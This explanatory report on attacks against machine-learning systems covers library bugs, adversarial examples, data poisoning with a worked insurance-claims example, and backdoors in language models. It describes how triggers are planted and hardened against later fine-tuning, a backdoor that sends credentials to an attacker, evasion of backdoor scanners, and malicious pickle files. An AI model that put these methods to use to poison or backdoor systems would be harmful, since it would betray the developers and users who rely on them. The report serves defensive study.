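Most of these models date from late 2025. Gray Swan has run further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A separate benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4% when a fixed set of rules does. These rates don't show that models have got worse, because the competition counts every failed draft by every participant, and *INFUSE* uses different attacks on different models.

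### Bugs in the code around the model

Every input passes through ordinary software before it reaches a model. A serving program accepts the request over a network, another program decodes the image or sound, and a numerical library arranges the result into arrays. An input that one of these programs handles badly can crash it, corrupt its memory or change the numbers that the model receives. The serving program faces these risks whenever it trusts a size or data type that the sender supplied.

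Of the packages that Xiao and colleagues examined in 2017, TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and depended on 97 Python modules. Caffe had only 127,000 lines but relied on 137 other libraries. All fifteen flaws they list with catalogue numbers were in libraries that the packages depended on, so a developer who reviewed only the machine-learning code would have missed every one.

Twelve of the fifteen bugs could crash a program or make it hang. One was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function for padding arrays never finished if it received an empty one. Xiao and colleagues used a crafted sound file to make a sound classifier hang this way. They demonstrated both this attack and the one that used the bitmap to take control of a computer, but they only argued that the memory bugs made wrong classifications possible.

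In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) produced wrong answers by adapting fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. A wrong answer doesn't normally crash a program, so a fuzzer would miss it. They therefore made a face-detection program crash whenever it failed to find a face, and suppressed the crashes that came from reading the file. The fuzzer then recorded only the pictures in which the program found no face.

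After altering one portrait 10.1 million times, researchers had a picture in which a face-detection program found no face. The program's image library, OpenCV, had rendered the file incorrectly, while Google Photos displayed the same file as a recognisable person. The attack required no knowledge of the model's parameters because the face was damaged before the image reached the model.

In all, they found seven bugs, and some had effects that evasion can't achieve. Malheur, a program that groups malware by behaviour, could open a crafted archive that overwrote part of its memory, including data about files that other people had submitted. One bad input could thus change the results for good ones. (For this demonstration, they turned off a standard protection that randomises where programs store things in memory, so a real attack would have been harder.)

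Another bug involved very large numbers in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and NumPy, which it relies on. Computers often store numbers in a format with limited precision, and a large integer can lose its last digits when software converts it to that format. Stevens and colleagues mixed number types in the training data, and the resulting conversion drastically changed a model's coefficients without any error message.

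Software maintainers took the silent errors less seriously. Bugs that allowed crashes or code execution received numbers in the public vulnerability catalogue, but bugs that only made the model give wrong answers did not, and maintainers marked many of those "won't fix". Counts from the catalogue therefore probably miss many such bugs. The same gap probably affects part of the much larger collection in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers 3,049 vulnerabilities from the catalogue and from open-source tools.

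The bugs that Xiao, Stevens and their colleagues found are good evidence that data can cause this class of fault. But the bugs are old and maintainers have patched many of them, so they don't reliably indicate how common such faults are in the software that companies run now.

### What stops these inputs

The obvious defence against ill-formed input is to check the format first. Stevens and colleagues had 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, and tried opening each with a separate image library before passing it on. Only seven got through, or 0.22%. (The paper prints 0.0022%, apparently a fraction with a percent sign added. It also says elsewhere that most of the crashing images were valid, which is hard to square with this result.)

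The same check accepted the portraits with the undetected faces, because those were correctly formatted JPEG files. A format check can't recognise a valid file that the next program will misread. It is no help against adversarial examples either:

| Input | Correct format? | What goes wrong | Effect of a format check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitmap with a false size in its header | No | The file reader | Usually stops it | Patch the reader |
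| Portrait that OpenCV draws incorrectly | Yes | The file reader | None | Patch the reader |
| Picture with a small adversarial change | Yes | The model | None | Retraining helps in part |
| Email with hidden instructions | Yes | The model | None | Retraining helps in part |

A patch can remove a bug for good. Evasion has no equivalent, although adversarial training comes closest. The developer creates altered examples during training, gives them their correct labels, and minimises a combined loss:

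½ ℓ(θ; x, y) + ½ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)

The training program recomputes the alteration δ as the model's parameters θ change, so the altered examples are computed against the current model. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. Training on random noise or combining twelve networks barely helped. But the 17.9% applies to the one-step attack they trained against, and when the improved network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

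Another option is to clean up each picture before the model receives it, to try to remove the adversarial change. Jia and colleagues tried six such methods on the earlier group of commercial models, using a smaller set of 100 pairs per model. Their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with no defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression, and 58.7% after the most effective method, which uses a neural network to restore the image. That method helps, but it still fails more than half the time, so an insurer couldn't rely on it.

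Limiting how often each user can query a model slows down attacks that rely on trial and error. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute. The limit doesn't stop a transfer attack that works on the first try.

Since developers can't yet train a model to resist every crafted input, Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing the rest of the system so that a wrong output does less harm, for instance by restricting what an agent can do after it has handled text from strangers. Tracy's insurer could easily do something similar by having its software check, before paying a claim, whether the patient is on the list of people it insures, because an input that lowers the claim's score from 5.3 to 4.9 doesn't change that list.

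## How does crafted training data change what a model learns?

The claimant had to lower a false claim's score from 5.3 to 4.9 to get it past Tracy's classifier. Someone who can add records to the training data can move the cut-off instead, without changing the claim.

Suppose Tracy's table has 90 genuine claims with a mean score of 2. Before she trains, the attacker adds ten claims that score 12 and labels them genuine. The centre for genuine claims becomes

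(90 × 2 + 10 × 12) / 100 = 3

The fraudulent centre is still 8, so the cut-off rises from 5.0 to (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5. The insurer now approves the claim at 5.3, although the claim itself has not changed. It also approves every other claim that scores between 5.0 and 5.5, including claims from people with no connection to the attacker.

### Attacking through someone else's training run

In evasion, θ stays fixed and the attacker searches for a change to x. In data poisoning, the attacker chooses a set of planted records P, and the victim's own training program turns them into parameters:

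choose P to maximise A(θ̂), where θ̂ = argmin over θ of the total loss on D and P together

Here A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. For the claims attack, A could be 1 if the model approves a claim at 5.3 and 0 if it rejects it. The attacker's problem is bilevel because one optimisation (the victim's training) sits inside another. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe such problems as intractable in general, though approximate methods exist. A brute-force search would have to retrain the model for every set of records it considered.

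Tracy's classifier is simple enough to attack by hand. Planting k claims with score s moves the genuine centre by k(s − 2)/(90 + k), so one claim that scores 93 moves it as far as ten that score 12. More genuine data weakens the attack. With 900 genuine claims instead of 90, the ten planted claims would raise the cut-off only to about 5.05, and the insurer would still refuse the claim at 5.3.

### What the attacker has to control

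Some attackers can only flip labels, as spammers do when they report their own messages as legitimate mail. If an attacker relabels ten fraudulent claims that score 8 as genuine, the genuine centre moves to 2.6 and the cut-off to 5.3 (assuming the remaining fraudulent claims still average 8). The claim at 5.3 is still not approved, because the classifier approves only scores below the cut-off. Label flipping is weaker than planting because the attacker is limited to the scores of existing claims. In the experiments by Steinhardt and colleagues, adding copies of real records with the wrong label also did much less damage than adding records designed for the attack.

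In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the inputs but every label is correct. Suppose thirty real patients with unusual but honest bills file claims that score 6, and the insurer's staff correctly mark them genuine. The centre moves to (90 × 2 + 30 × 6)/120 = 3, the same shift as before, and a reviewer checking each record will find nothing wrong. An attacker can also alter a photograph of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to people, but an image classifier's internal numbers for it resemble those for one particular cat. A person labels the photograph "dog", and training on it pulls the classifier's answer for that cat towards "dog".

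In an indiscriminate poisoning attack, the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible, which Steinhardt and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause errors on particular inputs, such as claims near 5.3, and may hardly change overall accuracy.

A backdoor is harder still to notice. Bhuiyan and Rahman describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a training set and labelled them as speed limits. The resulting model recognised ordinary signs correctly but took any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit. This attacker needs access twice, first to the training data and later to an input, where the trigger has to appear. (Backdoors can also arrive in downloaded weights, with no access to the victim's data at all.)

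Tracy's classifier is too simple to hold a backdoor, because its two parameters only compare a score with a cut-off. If she adds a parameter for each clinic code, the attacker can plant genuine-looking records with a code that no real clinic uses. Training will then associate the code with approval, and no legitimate record will contradict that association. Tracy's test data won't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't contain the code.

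### Checking the 3% figure

Bhuiyan and Rahman write that poisoning 3% of a training set lowers accuracy by 11%, even under strong defences. They cite Steinhardt and colleagues, and the number is correct for one of the four datasets in that study. In that dataset, a linear classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative got 12% of its test reviews wrong. After the researchers added 750 poisoned reviews to the 25,000 original training reviews, it got 23% wrong. Its accuracy therefore fell by 11 percentage points, from 88% to 77%.

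Steinhardt and colleagues call the defence simple, so "strong defences" is a generous description. It used two filters, one to remove records too far from the centre of their class and the other to remove records too far out along the line between the two centres. It was strong because the filters used the true centres, which a real defender wouldn't know. The attacker also had the advantage of full knowledge of the clean data and the defender's method.

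To build their attack, they repeatedly found the record that passed the filters and that the current model got most wrong, added it, and adjusted the model. The same procedure gives a limit on what any attacker could do. Training picks the θ with the lowest loss, so for any θ that the researchers care to try, the loss after poisoning can't exceed

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y)

The sum runs over the n clean records, ε is the number of poisoned records divided by n, and the maximum is over all records that the filters would accept. If some θ makes this value small, no set of poisoned records can do much harm. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes that new data resemble the clean training data and that the filters remove few important clean records.

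Two image datasets were much harder to attack than the reviews. Errors stayed at or below 4% even when ε was 30%, both for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and for telling dogs from fish. The reviews were easier to attack because the classifier used 89,527 words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, which made bad records easier to hide from the filters. The 3% result therefore applies to one dataset and is not a general rule.

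### Getting the records into the dataset

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker can add records. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could add them to a dataset collected from the web. The $60 price and the attack on Wikipedia's snapshots both come from that paper. The same $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million images. In earlier experiments, researchers had planted targeted errors and backdoors by controlling as little as 0.001% of the data.

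The buyer of a lapsed domain can replace the pictures there but not the captions, which the dataset's maintainers publish in a fixed list. A clean-label attacker faces the same restriction in principle. But nobody compares hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions, so the buyer can look for a domain with useful captions and put up pictures that don't match them.

The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. They proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each file so that downloaders could detect replacements, and six of the ten datasets they studied adopted the idea. Hashes don't protect against material that was already bad when the maintainers collected it, and checking them also rejects files with harmless changes such as resizing.

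An attacker may be able to poison pretraining data without buying anything. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied text posted through public discussion pages on other people's websites and concluded that this route is feasible. They also developed a way to estimate whether such text survives web crawling and the clean-up that follows, which most earlier studies had ignored.

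### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. That made large language models look relatively safe, because bigger models train on more text, and a fixed percentage of it soon becomes impractical to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poison needed grows with the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

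Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

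A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

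The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The effect varied somewhat between models. In the charts Anthropic published, the smallest model picked up the backdoor last, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others.

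It makes sense that the number of poisoned documents would matter more than their share of the training data. As with the unused clinic code, hardly any clean text contains the trigger, so adding more clean text does little to change what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

They found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples it had seen. They then tried fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or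 100,000. One formula that they fitted to these results is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. It implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about a sixth more poison for an 80% success rate. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The number also depends on the training settings. When they raised the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters, 20 poisoned examples were enough instead of 90.

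The main objection is that gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment didn't involve stealing data or reading a system's memory, and that the largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, so the experiment didn't test whether a developer's filters would have removed pages of random tokens.

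### When 250 is not enough

No experiment in 2026 seems to have repeated the pretraining test on a much larger model. Several have tested other behaviours, mostly in fine-tuning. They support the idea that the count matters, and they also show that it varies widely with the behaviour.

The clearest test is in *SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors that make a model send hidden requests to other software (tool calls) when a trigger appears. Across 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, backdoors usually worked. Clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor was easy to detect when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

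Results also depend on what counts as success. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model answer a harmful request with "Sure". About 50 examples were enough for two Llama models, which then often went on to give the harmful answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to say "Sure" from about 50 examples, but it stopped there without giving the harmful answer.

Two other experiments succeeded with about 90 examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) got models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

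Complex behaviour is harder to plant during pretraining, because the backdoor has to survive all the training that follows. Souly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, but those that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. For the largest model in the 2025 experiment, 0.1% would be about 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as much as the 250 documents contained. These studies looked only at the text that models write. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines the harder question of whether poisoned pretraining data can make a finished agent carry out an action the attacker chose.

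| Source | Training | Planted behaviour | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 documents | 100 documents |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | 50–90 examples at the usual settings | |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | Answering "Sure" to harmful requests | About 50 examples | |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning | Reaction to input length | 90 examples | |
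| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | Complying instead of refusing | About 90 examples | |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | About 1,000 examples | Fewer than 750 |

These experiments used different models, settings and definitions of success, so the table gives a rough range and no exact ranking of difficulty.

The share of bad data still matters when the damage is indiscriminate. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of language models' training tokens and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ, where C and a changed with model size and training length.

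The exponent a should be 2, by a simple argument. Near the minimum of a smooth loss, a small change in θ raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change, and the change is proportional to ε. Tracy's classifier behaves this way. When 10% of the claims labelled genuine are planted claims that score 12, the centre moves by 1, which adds 1 to the average squared distance for honest genuine claims. At 5%, the centre moves by 0.5, which adds 0.25. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that weren't whole numbers, and they suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data could be the reason.

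### Filtering the data

The ten planted claims that score 12 would be easy to remove. Suppose honest genuine claims score between 0 and 4, and Tracy discards any claim labelled genuine that scores more than 4 points from the centre. If she knows the true centre is 2, a planted claim can score at most 6, and the attacker needs thirty of them instead of ten. The thirty honest but unusual claims in the clean-label example would all pass this filter.

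In practice, Tracy has to compute the centre from a table that includes the planted claims. In that case, 23 planted claims that score 7 are enough. They raise the centre to 3.02, and the filter keeps them because 7 is within 4 points of that, so they shift the filter as well as the cut-off.

Steinhardt and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale. When their filters used centres computed from the poisoned data, an ε of 30% raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 1% to 40%. At an ε of 5% or less, they could guarantee that the damage would be small. Later papers, including *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) and *Phantom Transfer* (2026), report attacks that get past data-level defences.

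Filters for language models often look for improbable text, such as a strange phrase that could be a trigger. Real data contain many strange phrases, so these filters also flag harmless documents. The attack in *MetaBackdoor* needs no improbable text for them to detect, because any ordinary text of the right length activates the backdoor.

### Training that tolerates bad records

Tracy could also use a method that gives extreme records less influence. If she set the genuine centre to the median instead of the mean, the ten claims at 12 would barely move it. As long as most claims are honest, the median stays within the range of honest scores, however high the planted ones are. This doesn't stop a backdoor, because only the planted records contain the trigger, so there are no honest records with the trigger to counteract them.

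*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) belongs to a line of work on defenses that guarantee a decision won't change if an attacker plants up to a certain number of records, whatever they contain. In the simplest version, the developer splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Each planted record can affect only one model. If 51 models vote 40 to 11 to refuse a claim, an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to reverse the decision, so up to 14 planted records can't change it.

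The guarantee also covers backdoors, but the number of models needed grows with the number of planted documents. To withstand 250 of them, a developer would need at least 501 models, and even then the guarantee would hold only when the vote was unanimous. Each model would learn from about 0.2% of the data, which is far too little to train a useful large language model.

### Retraining

If Tracy retrains on the same table, she will get the same cut-off of 5.5. To bring it back to exactly 5.0, she has to find and remove the planted claims before retraining.

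Retraining a large language model from scratch is very expensive, so developers would rather continue training on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades, which it sometimes does. Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened the switch to German. When they put all the poisoned data at the beginning of a fine-tuning run, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

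Training on people's preferences can also disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after the model trained on clean pairs of better and worse answers. But an attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data may be able to reach the preference data too. The paper also studies attackers who swap the better and worse answers in examples that contain the trigger.

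Later training may not remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. In Souly and colleagues' own test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not eliminate it. Those examples paired German questions with English answers, directly opposing the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does wouldn't know which examples to write.

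## How can a model obtained from outside carry an attack?

Tracy can search her own table of claims for planted records. But if she downloads a model someone else trained, she gets its parameters but not its training data. Suppose she replaces her one-number score with a language model that reads the doctor's notes in each claim. She downloads a pre-trained one from Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, and fine-tunes it on the insurer's claims.

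A downloaded model can harm its user in two ways. The file may load correctly but contain a backdoor in the model's parameters, or weights. Or the file may contain code that runs on the user's computer while it loads, regardless of the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate problems, calling the backdoor "model poisoning" and the code "malware".

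Bhuiyan and Rahman's definition of a malformed-input attack requires an unintended output, so only the backdoor clearly fits it. A file that steals passwords as it loads but then gives Tracy a good model doesn't cause a wrong decision about a claim.

### Weights that survive fine-tuning

Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, looked for weights that would keep the backdoor after the victim fine-tuned the model. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's training settings. In some experiments the attacker has the victim's fine-tuning data, and in others only a different dataset for a similar task.

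Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to inputs that contain the trigger. Let L_FT be the victim's loss on the intended task, and FT(θ) the weights after fine-tuning. The attacker wants to

choose θ to minimise L_P(FT(θ))

while keeping the model's performance on normal inputs high enough to avoid suspicion. This problem is bilevel, like the one in data poisoning, so Kurita and colleagues looked at a single step of fine-tuning instead. With learning rate η, the step changes the poisoning loss by about

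−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

The dot multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. For a model with two weights and gradients of (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the result is −5, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.05. The victim's training is wearing the backdoor away. To prevent this, the attacker minimises

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The added term is zero unless the gradients conflict, and λ sets its weight. An attacker without the victim's data computes ∇L_FT on the substitute dataset. Kurita and colleagues call this method RIPPLe.

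They combined it with a change to the trigger words themselves. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment it knows. Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that rarely appears in the victim's data, so they chose rare triggers such as "cf" and "mn". Before running RIPPLe, they performed what they call embedding surgery:

1. Find ten words that strongly suggest the attacker's chosen answer, such as "great" for a positive film review.
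2. Fine-tune a separate model on clean data and average its embeddings for those ten words.
3. Overwrite the embedding of each trigger with this average.

The model then starts out treating "cf" much as it treats "great". In Tracy's case, the attacker would make the model treat a rare abbreviation in the doctor's notes as strong evidence that a claim is genuine.

Kurita and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, a widely used language model, using it to judge film reviews, detect offensive posts and filter spam. The flip rate is how often the trigger made the model classify a negative review as positive, or an offensive post or spam email as acceptable. The table compares their full method with simply training the model on poisoned examples before release. The last two columns give performance on normal inputs (accuracy for reviews, and a score that balances the two classes for the other tasks).

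| Task | Attacker's data | Flip rate, simple poisoning | Flip rate, full method | Normal score, clean model | Normal score, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Same as victim's | 100% | 100% | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Film reviews | Other film reviews | 14.5% | 100% | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| Offensive posts | Same as victim's | 99.2% | 100% | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Offensive posts | Other comments | 74.2% | 96.7% | 80.2 | 80.7 |
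| Spam | Same as victim's | 97.1% | 57.8% | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Spam | Other emails | 97.3% | 60.5% | 99.0 | 68.8 |

Simple poisoning probably looks better on spam only because the model called almost everything legitimate. Its normal score fell to 41.0, too low for any victim to deploy the filter. The full method kept spam filtering intact only when the attacker had the victim's data, and even then the attack failed on about two emails in five. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam has so many obvious signs of being spam that a few odd words can't outweigh them.

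Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and smaller batches weakened the attack on film reviews. The flip rate fell from 100% to 63.1%, though accuracy also fell by about two points. For offensive posts, the flip rate stayed at 100% when the attacker had the victim's data. Triggers can also look ordinary. The method reached a 100% flip rate on film reviews with the names of five technology companies as triggers, so the trigger in a medical claim could be the name of a clinic.

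### Persistence in larger models

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a more damaging backdoor in models that write software. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The researchers then trained the model further, as an innocent developer might, first by fine-tuning it on successful examples of software work and then by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks.

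A hardened version used the same principle as RIPPLe. Before releasing the model, the attacker strengthened the backdoor and reduced its conflict with the developer's likely training, without having the developer's data.

| Model size | Backdoor | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Hardened | 21% | 22% |
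| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Hardened | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Hardened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all worked 100% of the time before the developer's training, so fine-tuning removed most of their effect and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change from 7% to 8% is one case.

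The largest model might not fool anyone, since a developer who compared it with the original would notice the drop in performance. The original solved 33.7% of a set of software problems, and the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%. The experiment therefore shows that backdoors can persist, but not that an attacker can plant one in a capable coding model without making it much worse at coding.

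Other experiments also found that backdoors can survive training on clean data. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, searched for trigger words whose gradients agreed with those of the normal task. They report that this kept more than 99% of the backdoor's effect through several rounds of fine-tuning, while ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70%. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoor in a base model persisted through fine-tuning on entirely clean data. The length-triggered backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* still worked about 40% of the time after training on an unrelated task. The backdoored model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

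Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe attacks in which this rounding activates the attacker's behaviour. A developer who tests only the full-precision model can therefore miss an attack that appears in the compressed version they deploy.

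### Finding or removing the backdoor

Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without being given the trigger or its effect. It relies partly on memorisation. When given the special markers that normally surround a user's message, a backdoored model may reproduce pieces of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner extracts recurring phrases from this output and tests whether each one behaves like a trigger. Triggers tend to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

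According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because so few clean models were tested, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Microsoft itself warns that the method works less well when the malicious output varies.

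A test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts some doubt on the memorisation step, because only one of 512 passages sampled from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, which is probably harder to leak than a fixed phrase.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models so that others could compare detection methods. Their most successful detection method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into test prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test configurations.

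The researchers had added the real trigger to the list, which a defender can't do. A defender could try every token individually, but a three-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possibilities. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger. One backdoor had no trigger phrase and made the model write negatively about a particular person whenever the conversation turned to him.

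Attackers can also adapt to a known test. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed on both backdoors that the attacker had trained to evade it.

Removing an unknown backdoor looks more promising. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor would disappear too. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals, though their counts of surviving backdoors add up to 44, so the true share may be closer to 62%. After the model was trained to ignore the known trigger, the original attack worked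 less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

However, traces of the original trigger remained visible inside the model, and the attackers in these experiments hadn't hardened their backdoors against later training. If a scanner flags Tracy's model, discarding it is still safer than trying to clean it. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes discarding as the main option.

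### Files that run code when they load

Python's pickle format can store almost any object because it stores the steps for rebuilding it. A small interpreter follows these steps and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Some steps add a number or a piece of text to the stack. Others look up a Python function by name or call that function with arguments from the stack. When the steps end, the item on top of the stack is the rebuilt object.

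A benign model file uses these steps to call functions that turn stored numbers into arrays. A malicious file instead names a function that runs operating-system commands and supplies a command as the argument. Python runs the command during deserialisation, with the same permissions as Tracy's program, before anyone has given the model an input. The remaining steps can still rebuild a working model, so she may notice nothing. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists what earlier researchers found in such files on Hugging Face, including code that stole credentials and code that gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

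Weights-only formats such as SafeTensors avoid this by storing only the numbers, with no instructions for calling functions. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has a weights-only loader that still reads pickle files but blocks any function outside a short approved list. This loader has been the default since version 2.6. Neither measure affects a backdoor in the weights, so if Tracy converts a poisoned model to SafeTensors, it is still poisoned.

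A published model includes more than weights. Many language models come with a chat template, which arranges the user's message and other instructions into the text that the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can put a backdoor in the template without changing the weights or the training data. A scanner that examines only the weights would miss this backdoor. Configuration files also need to be checked if the program that loads the model follows instructions in them to fetch and run extra code.

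The loading program can also undo the protection. The language library flair switches off PyTorch's weights-only loader because its models need functions that the loader blocks. Keras, another machine-learning library, lets developers store their own Python functions inside a model, and newer versions have a safe mode that guards against malicious ones. But Smith and Ingram warn that Keras falls back on its older, vulnerable code when a model file comes from an old version. An attacker can exploit this by supplying an old-format file, even if the victim's Keras is up to date.

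### How common are dangerous files?

Smith and Ingram cite press reports of more than 100 malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024 and others in early 2025. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. These counts depend on how hard people search, so they can't establish how many malicious files exist.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. Pickle use may not have fallen by that much, because the two studies counted differently. Qin and colleagues included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier count included older ones. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by their extensions, while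 Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's scan results and checked any files that lacked them.

Switching everyone to PyTorch's safer loader would cause trouble for honest developers. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 contained at least one model that the loader would not load.

Hugging Face therefore scans pickle files and labels them. The 929 repositories contained 9,544 pickle models, of which Hugging Face had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", with no valid result for the rest. The "unsafe" figure is not a count of attacks, since Qin and colleagues treated all 21 models as harmless when they measured the scanners' false alarms.

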